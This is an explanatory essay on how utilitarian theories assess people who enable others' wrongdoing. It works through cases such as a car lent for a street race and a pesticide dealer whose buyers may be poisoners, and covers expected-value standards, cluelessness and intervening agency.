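# Utilitarian responsibility for enabling other people's wrongdoing

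## The question and the terms it needs

In moral philosophy, an enabler is someone whose act gives another person the means or opportunity to do wrong. The person who then commits the wrong is the principal. Enablers can be gun sellers, chemistry teachers or friends who lend their spare keys, and many mean no harm. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, so they need an account of how responsible people are when their acts have bad effects only because someone else chose to misuse what they supplied.

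In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Saba Bazargan-Forward (2016) describes a case called Race. A woman wants to take part in a reckless and illegal drag race, but her car is in the repair shop. Another person lends her one, knowing she plans to race it. During the race she hits and seriously injures an uninvolved pedestrian. Without the loan, the woman could not have raced and the pedestrian would not have been harmed.

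Three questions about the lender are easily confused: whether the lender acted wrongly, whether the lender is blameworthy, meaning deserving of blame, and whether the lender is accountable, meaning liable to bear costs because of what happened. On Bazargan-Forward's definition, a person is accountable for a harm when others may impose losses on that person, to prevent the harm or to compensate its victims, without wronging that person.

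The answers can differ. Suppose the borrower had lied and said that she needed the car to visit her mother in hospital. Few people would then blame the lender, although the loan led to the same damage. If she had instead raced and hit nobody, there would be no victim to compensate, but the lender would have put other people at the same risk, and a critic could still call the loan wrong. Bazargan-Forward also describes a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal who takes it for a joyride and wrecks some property. If the vandal escapes, the victims may demand compensation from the worker, who never foresaw the theft.

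Everyday English uses "responsible" for all of this, but philosophers often use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge someone morally responsible is, roughly, to credit them with certain powers and capacities and to see their behaviour as coming from the exercise of those powers and capacities. This sense fits the question about blame best. A lender could be responsible in this sense without owing anyone money.

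### Results as the measure

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure results by well-being and count everyone's well-being equally. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, points out that this standard is both very broad and very narrow. It takes in the well-being of any creature, anywhere, at any time, so the pedestrian's injuries matter as much as the same injuries to the lender's own child would. But nothing other than well-being matters in itself. The race was illegal, but to a utilitarian that matters only so far as breaking the law reduces well-being.

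Eggleston suggests imagining the whole world that would follow from each act open to the agent, then ranking those worlds by the well-being they contain. The act that leads to the top-ranked world is obligatory, and if several tie for the top, the agent may do any of them. Besides lending or simply refusing, the lender in Race could refuse and try to talk the woman out of racing, or refuse and warn the police. An act that does some good is still wrong if the agent could have done better.

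*Act utilitarians* apply this test to individual acts. They call an act right exactly when no other act open to the agent would have produced more well-being. *Rule utilitarians* apply the test to systems of rules. They call an act right exactly when it is permitted by the system that would produce the most well-being if people generally accepted it.

The two versions often agree, but they can conflict. Suppose the lender has excellent evidence that this race, on a deserted road at dawn, will hurt nobody and delight everyone in it. An act utilitarian may have to approve of the loan. A rule utilitarian asks what would happen if people generally accepted a rule that let them lend cars for street races whenever they felt sure of the outcome. People are often sure and mistaken, particularly about their friends, so such a rule would probably lead to deaths, and the loan is wrong even if this race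 ends safely. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, applies the same reasoning to doctors and gives the act utilitarian's objection that other people's mistakes should not make this act wrong if this agent is not making one. Rule utilitarians can answer that it is arrogant to think oneself less prone to error than everybody else.

Some utilitarians would exclude the rule version from the family. *Types of Utilitarianism*, in the online textbook by Chappell and co-authors, reserves the word "consequentialism" for views that assess a thing directly by its own consequences. It also notes that many leading utilitarians now prefer a scalar version of the theory, which ranks acts as better or worse without drawing a sharp line between right and wrong. A scalar utilitarian would say that lending the car was worse than refusing, by the difference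 in well-being, and might not go on to call it wrong, though that word is harder to do without when someone has to decide whether to lend.

### A standard of rightness and a method of deciding

A standard of rightness fixes what makes an act right or wrong, while a method of deciding is what a person uses to choose what to do, such as when a friend asks for the keys. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the standard to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Utilitarians almost always offer maximising well-being as a standard, and hardly any of them recommend it as an everyday method.

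Brad Hooker, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), gives four reasons for this, and all of them apply to lenders. The lender usually lacks detailed information about what will happen. Getting it may take more effort than the decision justifies. Even with the information, the lender may miscalculate, especially when hurried or biased by fondness for the borrower. And if everyone decided by calculation, people might fear that their neighbours would lie and steal whenever the total seemed to favour it. Hooker adds that philosophers dispute this last reason more than the others.

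So a utilitarian can advise people to keep to a simple habit, such as never lending a car to anyone who means to race it, and still hold that the loan would be wrong because of its effects on people. Eggleston goes further and argues that the best method for most people would be close to common-sense morality. A person who had absorbed it would care about honesty or promises for their own sake, and would feel guilty about lying or breaking a promise even when convinced it was for the best.

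Critics reply that advice about habits does not change the theory's verdicts. If lending the car would have produced the most well-being, an act utilitarian must say that a person who refused out of good habit acted wrongly, even though a utilitarian upbringing would have taught that person to refuse. The critics are right about this, but how serious the problem is depends on how often good habits fail to produce the best results. That probably does not happen very often when people are deciding whether to lend things to reckless drivers.

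### Doing, allowing, enabling and persuading

Suppose a drunk driver hits a cyclist on the way home from a party. The driver *does* the harm. The host, who watched the driver stagger to the car and could have taken the keys, *allows* it. A guest who lent the driver the car *enables* it. A friend who talked the driver out of calling a taxi *persuades* the driver to do what causes it.

Bazargan-Forward distinguishes enabling, which supplies means the other person lacked, from persuading, which draws that person's attention to reasons for acting. Bazargan-Forward suspects that the difference matters morally but does not pursue it. For a utilitarian, it could matter only through its results. It may well do so, because a persuader can create a wish to do wrong, while an enabler typically helps someone who already has one.

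Philosophers disagree about how to classify enabling, partly because they have used the word for different things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Philippa Foot used it for removing a barrier that would have halted a harmful sequence of events, and she classed it as a way of allowing harm. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, agrees that every enabling is an allowing, but she does not count every removal of a barrier as an enabling. If a boulder is rolling towards a trapped man and somebody drives off in the man's own car, which was shielding him, on her view the driver does harm rather than enabling it.

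Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, takes the opposite view. He argues that when a rich country sells arms to a dictatorship that uses them to terrorise its population, the seller contributes to the harm rather than merely failing to prevent it. He thinks that knowingly giving others the means of doing harm is a particularly problematic way of contributing. Race is like the arms sale, because the lender hands over a car rather than removing a barrier.

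The label matters to anyone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard summarises a scale that Barry and Gerhard Øverland defend in their book *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016). On this scale, people must bear the greatest costs to avoid doing harm, smaller costs to avoid enabling it, and smaller ones again to avoid merely allowing it. Barry and Øverland reason that doers and enablers usually "give rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have been fine if they had not been there, which is not true of a bystander. Doers rank above enablers because they have more control over whether they give rise to cost. Consequentialists reject the scale because they hold that doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it. They can still judge most killers more harshly than most bystanders, but only on other grounds, such as a difference in the likely results.

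Ordinary judgement gives the three-way scale some support. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014) gave 240 Americans on an online labour market one short story each about a runaway cart that injures a man called Tom. Depending on the version, John pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in its way, removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting clear. When people could answer only "doing harm" or "allowing harm", they mostly called the push doing harm and the failure to act allowing harm, and answers to the other two stories fell in between.

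The researchers then added "enabling harm" as an option for 240 new participants, and it became the most common answer for both of the stories in between. When John knew that Tom would be hurt, 53% chose it for the rock that blocked Tom's escape and 37% for the removal of the rock, where it received only one more response than "doing harm". When John could not have known, 77% and 63% chose it. In another experiment, on who owes compensation, people treated a guilty enabler more like someone who did harm, and an innocent enabler more like someone who allowed it.

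This is weak evidence about lenders and sellers, because nobody in the cart stories hands anything to a wrongdoer. The stories therefore leave out the second person whose choice makes Race hard. Also, 53% of participants chose "enabling" even when an innocent John pushed the cart, which philosophers regard as an obvious case of doing harm. Many people seem to choose the word when they want to judge someone leniently, regardless of how the harm was caused.

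### The pesticide dealer

In Race, the lender deals with one borrower and knows her plans. Many enablers deal with hundreds of people and know only that some small proportion will misuse what they get. An invented case with round numbers represents their situation.

A dealer sells a pesticide that gives each honest buyer 10 units of well-being. Some buyers use it to poison somebody, and each poisoning reduces well-being by 2,000 units. A share *p* of the buyers will misuse it this way, so *p* = 0.01 would mean one buyer in a hundred. The units only set the relative sizes of these effects, and a dealer could not measure them directly.

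The dealer does not want anybody poisoned. Similarly, the lender knew that the race would take place but need not have aimed at it. Jeremy Bentham called it oblique intention when someone brings about a result they expect but do not aim at. The figures leave open whether the dealer knows *p*, has a rough idea of it, or prefers not to ask, and whether another shop across the road sells the same product.

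### Two answers

One answer is that enabling is wrong only because of its expected results, meaning its possible results, each counted in proportion to its probability. On this answer, the lender in Race did wrong because the danger to people on the road far outweighs the value of an evening's racing. Likewise, if the expected poisonings outweigh the good that honest buyers get, the dealer ought to stop selling or find a safer way to sell. A rule utilitarian also judges by results, but asks what would result if people generally accepted a given rule about selling poisons. Neither version treats helping a wrongdoer as a fault in addition to the expected harm.

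The rival answer is that enabling can be wrong in itself. Its defenders call this wrong "complicity" and disagree about what it requires. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, argues that a person is an accomplice only if they perform some action that contributes to the wrong, and that performing such an action is always blameworthy. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, holds that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are blameworthy for it even if their part makes no causal contribution. Utilitarians have trouble accepting Lawson's view, since they have no basis for objecting to an act that predictably changes nothing for anyone.

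Both answers condemn the lender in Race. They are likely to differ on two other cases. In one, a dealer can be certain that a few customers are poisoners, but the dealer's sales do far more good than harm. In the other, a lender knows that the woman would borrow an equally fast car from a neighbour if refused.

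## Which effects of an act count: actual, intended, foreseen or foreseeable

Two dealers sell poison, and neither wants anyone to die. One knows that a few customers are poisoners, and the other has never thought about it. If a tin from either shop kills someone, the harm is the same. Utilitarians agree that whether the sale was right depends on its results, but they disagree about which results count: those that happened, those the dealer intended, those the dealer foresaw, or those the dealer should have foreseen.

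### Tyrrel and the stag

Jeremy Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, distinguished kinds of intention by imagining different versions of the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded on a stag hunt. In the version that bears on enablers, Tyrrel sees the king riding the same way as a stag. He wants to shoot the stag and has no wish to hurt the king, but he can see that a shot is as likely to kill one as the other. He shoots and kills the king. Bentham calls this killing intentional, but only obliquely. If Tyrrel had not thought of the king's death, or had seen no danger of it, the killing would have been unintentional. If he had shot the king in order to rob the body, it would have been directly intentional, even though he wanted the death only as a means.

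Bentham's test is whether the prospect of the result helped move the person to act. The robber would have no reason to shoot if he thought the king would survive, whereas the hunter would still shoot because he wants the stag. Most enablers who suspect wrongdoing are like the hunter. A dealer who has doubts about a customer, and sells for the money, would be just as happy to sell if the doubts were groundless.

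Bentham held that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, so an oblique intention is no better in itself than a direct one. He thought people call an intention good or bad in a looser sense, because of its consequences or the motive behind it.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick proposed a simpler usage, counting as intended every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He argued that people cannot escape responsibility for a foreseen bad consequence by pleading that they did not desire it, since in knowingly choosing the act they also chose the consequence. So a dealer who sells poison to a customer, fairly sure that the customer means to use it on somebody, cannot escape responsibility by saying that the poisoning was the customer's idea and that he regretted it.

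Sidgwick distinguished motives from intentions. A man who lies under oath to save a parent's life may have a good motive and a wrong intention. A bad motive can also accompany a right intention. In an example Sidgwick took from Bentham, a man acts out of malice when he prosecutes someone he believes to be guilty. Sidgwick thought the prosecutor should resist the temptation to insult his enemy or take unfair advantage of him. But if prosecuting is clearly his duty, and nobody else can do it as well, Sidgwick thought it would be absurd to tell him to drop the case because he cannot get rid of the malice.

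### The doctrine of double effect

Many philosophers, and theologians in a long Catholic tradition, think Sidgwick was wrong to lump intended and foreseen effects together. They accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to cause as an end or a means. As usually stated, the doctrine requires that the act be permissible apart from the harm, that the person aim only at the good effect, that the harm not be the means to it, and that the good be weighty enough to justify the harm.

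Defenders of the doctrine often argue from a pair of wartime cases. Two pilots each drop a bomb that kills twenty children, and both raids shorten the war by the same amount. The first pilot aims at a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will destroy the school next door. The second aims at the school, to terrify the enemy into surrendering. If the children had gone on a trip that morning, the first pilot would have been relieved, and his raid would still have worked. The second would have had to find out where the children had gone. His plan depends on their deaths, so following it would lead him to keep trying to kill them however circumstances changed. Defenders add that he uses the children's deaths as a tool, which wrongs them in a way that the other raid does not.

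Utilitarians reply that the two groups of children lost the same thing. They can agree that a pilot who would go looking for the children is more dangerous than one who would not, and has a worse character. But the danger lies in what that pilot would do on other occasions, and utilitarians can condemn those acts by their results. They deny that this raid, with its results held fixed, was any worse. Sidgwick's malicious prosecutor gives this view some support, since malice does not turn a duty into a wrong. The support is limited because the prosecutor, whatever he feels, is aiming at a just conviction, while the pilot is aiming at the deaths of innocent people. The reply offers another explanation of why the second raid seems worse, but it gives someone who already thinks it was worse no strong reason to change their mind.

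The dispute matters less for enablers than for bombers. An ordinary pesticide dealer doesn't intend any poisoning, so the doctrine of double effect mostly comes down to its last condition, that the good to honest customers be weighty enough to justify the deaths. A utilitarian applies nearly the same test, though the two may weigh the benefits against the deaths differently. The doctrine would make a bigger difference for a supplier who wants the wrong to happen, such as a gun seller who hopes the buyer will shoot a business rival.

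A cruder view, on which only intended results count, is much harder to defend. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sinnott-Armstrong describes a mother, Carol, who notices that some hamburger meat is rotten. She does not want to buy more, so she feeds it to her children and hopes for the best, and they fall ill. She did not intend to make them ill, so on the cruder view she did nothing wrong. The doctrine of double effect avoids this verdict, because saving the price of a hamburger does not justify making children sick.

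### Four standards and one sale

Consequentialists who set intention aside still have to choose between at least four standards of rightness.

- Actual results: an act is right if no alternative would have turned out better.
- Expected results, also called the prospective view: an act is right if no alternative has a higher expected value on the evidence the agent has. To get the expected value, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products.
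- Foreseen results: only those results count that the agent expected as certain or likely.
- Reasonably foreseeable results: those results count that a reasonable person in the agent's position would have expected, whether or not the agent did.

In 1981, Bart Gruzalski defended what he called foreseeable consequence utilitarianism. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, reports Gruzalski's example of a driver who overtakes at a dangerous spot and gets past safely. Gruzalski says that the driver was lucky but did not do the right thing, because the driver could not have foreseen that it would end well. Feldman classes the theory as a form of expected-value utilitarianism, and the two standards often give the same answers. They differ when the agent lacks evidence that a reasonable person would have had.

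Suppose that a farmer who has been buying from the dealer for twenty years buys one more tin and uses it to poison his brother. A refusal would have saved the brother. In some versions of the story, the brother's wife has written to the dealer that the farmer is threatening to poison her husband and has been asking how much it would take. The standards then give these verdicts on the sale:

| What the dealer had to go on | Actual | Expected | Foreseen | Foreseeable |
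| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning of any kind | wrong | right | right | right |
| The letter, left unopened under a pile of bills | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| The letter, read and taken for a family joke | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| The letter, read and believed | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

If the dealer had no warning, he acted wrongly only by the actual-results standard. In a similar case from Sinnott-Armstrong, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly and call it "blameless wrongdoing", while others find this absurd. The case raises the question of how far concerns about responsibility should limit what a moral theory can require of people, which Mason (2015) takes up in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*.

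The expected-results and foreseeable-results standards treat the unopened letter differently. A reasonable shopkeeper would have opened it, so the foreseeable-results standard takes its contents into account. On the evidence the dealer had, the sale looked like any other, so someone applying the expected-results standard can criticise the dealer only for breaking a separate duty to gather more evidence.

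When the dealer reads the letter and laughs it off, only the foreseen-results standard excuses the sale. This is a serious weakness, because people can then do less wrong by being obtuse. The standard does better with people who could not have known. Carol's young son Don, who has no idea that rotten meat makes people ill, feeds some to his little sister. Don neither foresaw nor could have foreseen her illness, but it was likely. Anyone who judges acts by their objectively likely results, whatever the agent could know, would have to say that Don acted wrongly.

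The table would also change if the story ended differently. If the dealer believes the letter and sells the tin anyway, but the farmer then changes his mind and sprays his beans, the sale is wrong by every standard except actual results. The dealer is in the same position as Gruzalski's driver.

### Jackson's doctor

In 1991 Frank Jackson published the best-known argument for switching from actual to expected results. In Feldman's retelling, a doctor named Jill can choose from three drugs for a patient with a nasty disease. Drug B will certainly cure him, with some uncomfortable side effects. Of drugs A and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. Feldman assigns values of +100 to a complete cure, +75 to the cure with side effects, −50 to no treatment and −100 to death. If A and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value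 of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Drug B has an expected value of 75, so on the prospective view Jill should prescribe it.

On the actual-results standard, the right act is to prescribe whichever of A and C is the cure, so Jill knows in advance that prescribing B is wrong, even though it is the only thing a decent doctor would do. The case also rules out the compromise of telling people to do whatever is most likely to be best, because drug B has no chance of being best. *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes Jackson's conclusion that nothing can guide a person's choice unless that person is in some way aware of it.

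Defenders of actual results can distinguish a standard of rightness from a method of deciding. Jill should use a sensible method, which will lead her to B, and nobody will blame her for doing something that is strictly wrong. They can also appeal to the way people give advice. A colleague who knows that C is the cure would tell Jill that she ought to prescribe C, and Jill would thank the colleague rather than answer that B is the right choice on her evidence. Someone who holds the prospective view can reply that the colleague has given Jill new evidence and so changed what she ought to do. That reply seems fair, and the distinction between standard and method remains awkward, because it involves recommending a method that sometimes leads people to do what they already know to be wrong.

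Feldman objects to one reason for the switch. Many utilitarians move to expected value because nobody can work out the actual results of an act, and they want a theory that people can use. Feldman argues that expected value is even harder to work out. A real doctor has far more than four options. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and counting doses and combinations, there are well over a million possible prescriptions. Each could have thousands of possible outcomes or more, and the doctor would need a value and a probability for every one. Utilitarians usually respond that rough estimates will do. Feldman replies that rough estimates should then also do for actual results, so the switch doesn't make the theory easier to use.

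Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives a good answer to part of Feldman's objection. A person can find out which of two acts has the higher expected value without first working out the expected value of each, as Feldman assumes they must. A dealer can estimate how much better or worse the world is likely to be with a sale than without it, and leave out the enormous number of things that the evidence gives no reason to connect with the sale. Feldman's practical objection also does not affect Jackson's example, because Jill knows all the numbers. The trouble there is that the actual-results standard cannot recommend the one act that avoids a gamble with the patient's life.

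Feldman mentions but sets aside another reason to doubt the actual-results standard. To say that an act was wrong because an alternative would have turned out better, one has to assume that there is a fact about how the alternative would have turned out. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that often there is not. His example is a psychopath who is thinking of wiring up a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. If he did it, billions of people might die and they might survive, but it is not true that they would die or that they would survive. So a theory that looks only at what *would* happen gives no grounds for condemning him, except perhaps that he exposes people to a risk, and Hájek thinks that this leaves out the deaths that make the risk so bad. If customers' decisions are chancy in the same way as the coin,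 there may also be no fact about what a particular buyer would have done if the dealer had said no.

Heydari Fard objects that expected-value reasoning can approve of morally bad decisions. In her example, somebody has stolen Jill's expensive watch, and Jill suspects the one Black person among six strangers in the room because of national crime statistics. Heydari Fard argues that decision theory would count this suspicion as rational, although Jill is clearly to blame. A dealer might similarly turn away whole groups of customers. However, a group's share of all crimes is very poor evidence about whether one member took one watch, so a careful reasoner would not have singled anyone out. A utilitarian would also count the insult and the loss to honest customers among the effects. But if a statistic did distinguish poisoners from farmers well, a utilitarian would have to weigh those harms against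 the lives saved, and could not reject in advance the practice of turning groups away.

### What one sale is worth

In the pesticide case, an honest buyer gains 10 units of well-being, a poisoning costs 2,000 units, and a share *p* of buyers are poisoners. If the dealer cannot tell the buyers apart, the expected value of one sale is

10(1 − *p*) − 2,000*p* = 10 − 2,010*p*.

This compares selling with refusing, which counts as zero. It assumes that if the dealer refuses, an honest buyer goes without and a would-be poisoner poisons nobody.

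If one buyer in every 1,000 is a poisoner, 1,000 sales on average give honest buyers 9,990 units of benefit and lead to one poisoning, which takes away 2,000. Each sale then has an expected value of +7.99, so selling is right on the prospective view. If one buyer in 100 is a poisoner, the same number of sales gives honest buyers 9,900 units on average, but ten poisonings take away 20,000. The expected value per sale falls to −10.1, and selling is wrong. The sale breaks even when 2,010*p* = 10, where *p* is the proportion of buyers who are poisoners, so *p* = 1/201, or just under half a percent.

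Nobody could measure well-being this precisely, but the break-even share of poisoners depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If an honest buyer gains *b* and a poisoning does harm *h*, the break-even share is *p* = *b*/(*b* + *h*). Doubling the harm to 4,000 or halving the benefit to 5 lowers it to 1 in 401. So a dealer whose estimate of the ratio may be off by a factor of two is unsure about the acceptable share of poisoners by roughly a factor of two. That is often good enough, for example when the true share is one in 10,000, which is far below the break-even point.

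The dealer may also be unsure about *p* itself. Suppose the dealer is 90% confident that one buyer in 1,000 is a poisoner, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 20. The probability that the next buyer is a poisoner is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. This is above the break-even point, and the expected value of the sale is about −1.9. The dealer therefore ought not to sell, despite being 90% confident that the trade does more good than harm. As in Jackson's doctor case, the most likely result can be a poor guide when a less likely one is much worse.

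The same numbers cause trouble for the other standards. If we judge each sale by its actual results, a sale to an honest buyer is right and a sale to a poisoner is wrong. In a town with one poisoner per 100 buyers, a dealer then acts rightly 99 times out of 100, even though the dealer does exactly the same thing every time and the sales together make the town worse off.

The foreseen-results standard does even worse if only certain or likely results count, as in Sidgwick's definition of intention. If one buyer in 100 is a poisoner, no single sale is likely to lead to a poisoning, so the standard permits every sale. Yet a dealer who sells 1,000 tins can be practically sure that some will be used to poison people, and the expected number is ten. The dealer would have foreseen this disaster, even though each of the sales that together led to it was permissible. The foreseeable-results standard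 has a similar problem, since no reasonable person would expect any particular buyer to be a poisoner.

The obvious fix is to count foreseen risks as well as foreseen results. The dealer, who knows that each tin has a one in 100 chance of causing a death, must then weigh that chance. The foreseen and foreseeable standards both become expected-value calculations, and they differ from the prospective view only in whose probabilities they use. The foreseen standard uses the dealer's own, however foolish, while the foreseeable standard uses those of a reasonable person in the dealer's place, who would have opened the letter.

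### Effects nobody can foresee

The formula covers only the buyer and the victim, but every sale has countless other effects. James Lenman based an objection to consequentialism on such effects in 2000. Chappell's *The Cluelessness Objection* (2023) reconstructs the argument in three premises. People have no idea what the long-term effects of their acts will be. According to consequentialism, those effects determine what people ought to do. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide action. If all three are true, consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

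The argument for the first premise starts from the way a tiny delay can change who is born. Suppose the dealer chats with the farmer for half a minute at the till. The farmer then pulls out into the road half a minute later and holds up a van. The van driver gets home slightly later, and that night his wife conceives a child from a different sperm. This child grows up, gets in other people's way, and changes which other children are born. After a few centuries the population consists of different people. It may include a dictator who would not otherwise have existed, or lack one who would have. Compared with these effects, 2,000 units of well-being is, in Lenman's phrase, a drop in the ocean.

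The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart hoped to avoid the problem by supposing that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, saw no good reason to believe this, and Greaves argues that it is false, because the number of people whose existence depends on a trivial act grows with each generation. One also cannot assume that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Someone who wins or loses a pound on each toss of a fair coin will be, on average, about 80 pounds away from even after 10,000 tosses, and the typical gap grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

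Samuel Elgin, in *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* (2015), compares two acts, A and B. Judging by foreseeable effects alone, A is better by 10 utiles (units of well-being). Each act also has 1,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the rest. Elgin calculates that B has more than a 40% chance of being the better act overall. This figure is correct if each unforeseen effect is worth one utile, up or down.

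This is less alarming when the foreseeable lead is larger. On the same assumptions, if A were ahead by 100 utiles, the chance that B is better would be only about 1%. But with a million unforeseen effects, that chance would rise back to about 47%, and a million is probably a low estimate for the whole future. So if the actual-results standard is correct, hardly anyone can be very confident that any act is right.

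Elgin's calculation does not undermine the prospective view. The unforeseen effects in it are as likely to be good as bad, so they add nothing to the expected value of either act, and A's is still higher by 10. Norcross illustrates this with a story in which a dictator lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. A coin toss, whose result the visitor never learns, settles whether another prisoner, Jones, will share Smith's fate or get the opposite one. Choosing life for Smith saves one and a half lives on average, and choosing death saves half a life.

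Norcross then adds a third prisoner, Wilson, whose fate is tied to Smith's by a separate coin toss. On average, two prisoners now survive if the visitor saves Smith and one survives if Smith dies. Saving Smith has a one in four chance of turning out worse, because both coins may have linked the others' survival to Smith's death, but that is no reason to let Smith die. Norcross argues that the choice would be equally clear with seven million other prisoners, since the visitor would know of one reason to save Smith and no reason not to.

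Lenman anticipated an appeal to expected value and gave two main replies. The first is that a single life is a very weak reason when so much else is at stake. Chappell answers that a life does not become less important when something bigger is going on elsewhere, and this seems right. The second is that the appeal depends on a principle of indifference, on which people should treat possibilities as equally probable when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Without some such principle, nothing rules out being 90% sure, for no reason, that refusing a sale leads to dictators.

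The principle of indifference is inconsistent in its general form. Greaves gives the example of someone about to take a book from a shelf. If the options are "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of one half, but if the options are all the possible colours, it gives red a much smaller one. Greaves argues that the principle is still safe to use in simple cases. The dealer has no more reason to think that selling will bring about a dictator and refusing will prevent one than to think the reverse, and it would be strange to think either more likely.

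On Greaves's argument, the dealer can ignore the van driver's remote descendants but not the possibility of a poisoning. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable, however unlikely, if the choice changes its probability in a definite way. Selling a tin raises the chance of a poisoning, even if only from zero to one in 10,000, so the dealer has to include that risk in the calculation.

Lenman's third premise is also open to doubt. Chappell imagines someone who must pull a magic lever left or right, knowing only that the fate of the world depends on which. No moral theory can help that person choose, but it would be odd to conclude that the fate of the world does not matter. Cluelessness is also a problem for non-consequentialists, because nearly everyone thinks that consequences matter to some extent. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*,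 holds that it should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real world outside their minds.

Greaves thinks the simple cases are harmless, but she takes seriously a harder problem that she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when people have specific reasons to expect lasting effects in one direction, other specific reasons to expect lasting effects in the opposite direction, and no good way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for instance, may make the population permanently larger, which could be good or bad for later generations. Chappell recommends sticking with the judgement that saving a child is good until someone offers a better one, because unknowable effects cannot guide anybody. This works less well here than in the simple cases, because people do have evidence about these effects, but the evidence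 conflicts. Cowen (2006) offers more limited reassurance, arguing that some short-run benefits are large enough to be worth pursuing even when the long run is very uncertain.

Pesticides have effects of this kind too. They raise harvests but kill insects that later harvests depend on. Selling one more tin to one farmer makes little difference to either effect, so the dealer can usually ignore them and focus on whether the buyer might poison someone, but a government deciding whether to license the product for a whole country has to consider them.

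## When another person's free choice stands between the act and the harm

The calculation for the pesticide dealer treats customers' choices like natural events, multiplying the share of customers who will poison somebody by the harm. Many people feel that this misses the main fact about the case, which is that the poisoner could have sprayed beans with the pesticide but chose to commit murder. Philosophers use the term "intervening agency" for a second person's free choice that comes between the first person's act and the harm. They disagree about whether such a choice matters beyond its effect on the probability of harm.

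### Hart and Honoré's principle

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out what later writers call the voluntary intervention principle. As Bazargan-Forward quotes it, a second person's "free, deliberate and informed intervention" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the two were not acting together and the second either intended the harm or recklessly risked it.

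The conditions exclude many cases, and in those the principle doesn't relieve the dealer. A customer who kills because a gang is holding his children hostage does not choose freely, and one who mistakes the poison for flour is not informed. If the dealer and the customer planned the murder together, they acted in concert. But the farmer who bought a tin and poisoned his brother meets every condition, so the principle relieves the dealer who sold it to him, apparently even if the dealer had read the warning letter and believed it. Separate rules about accomplices might still make such a dealer liable. The principle concerns only criminal responsibility, so someone could accept it and still hold that the dealer acted wrongly or owes the family compensation.

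According to Bazargan-Forward, Hart and Honoré defended the principle by appealing to agent causation, the theory that a person who acts freely starts a new chain of causes instead of continuing an existing one. On this theory, the chain of causes that led to the brother's death starts with the farmer.

Taken literally, this means that nobody ever causes anyone else to do anything freely, which is hard to believe. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, objects that it makes ordinary social life difficult to understand. A passer-by may freely give a tourist directions, yet the tourist's question caused the answer. Bazargan-Forward notes that nearly all libertarians, who think that free choices cannot be the inevitable results of earlier events, accept that other people can influence a decision without settling it. So the sale can be one of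 the causes of the poisoning even though the farmer could have chosen otherwise.

### Abrams and the terrorists

Alan Gewirth (1981), in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?*, used a similar principle to argue that some rights hold whatever the consequences. In his example, terrorists with nuclear weapons credibly threaten to destroy a distant city unless a lawyer named Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks that Abrams must refuse. He then has to explain why refusing would not violate the rights of the thousands who may die.

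Gewirth rejects three familiar explanations, at least as people usually state them. The first is that Abrams foresees the deaths but does not aim at them. Gewirth replies that manufacturers who put carcinogenic additives in food do not aim at deaths either, yet they are responsible for the deaths they expect to cause. The second is that Abrams only lets people die. Gewirth answers that someone who could easily throw a rope to a drowning man, and does not bother, is to blame for his death. The third is that Abrams owes his mother respect, but it is unclear how he respects thousands of other people by leaving them to die.

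Gewirth accepts an explanation he calls the principle of the intervening action. Suppose A's act or omission leads to harm to C, but only through B's action. Under this principle, A is not morally responsible for the harm if B knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or produces it recklessly. Gewirth's reasons are that B's action is the more direct cause and that, unlike A's, it is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs. He illustrates the principle with Martin Luther King, whose critics held him responsible for the riots and deaths that followed civil rights demonstrations. Gewirth replies that the responsibility lay with King's opponents, who intervened.

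Few people now would side with King's critics, but that does not show that the principle is correct, because a consequentialist can also say that King was right to march, since the marches did far more good than harm. A better test would be someone who organises a parade just for fun, knowing that a mob is waiting for a pretext to attack. It is much less attractive to say that this person bears no responsibility for the injuries.

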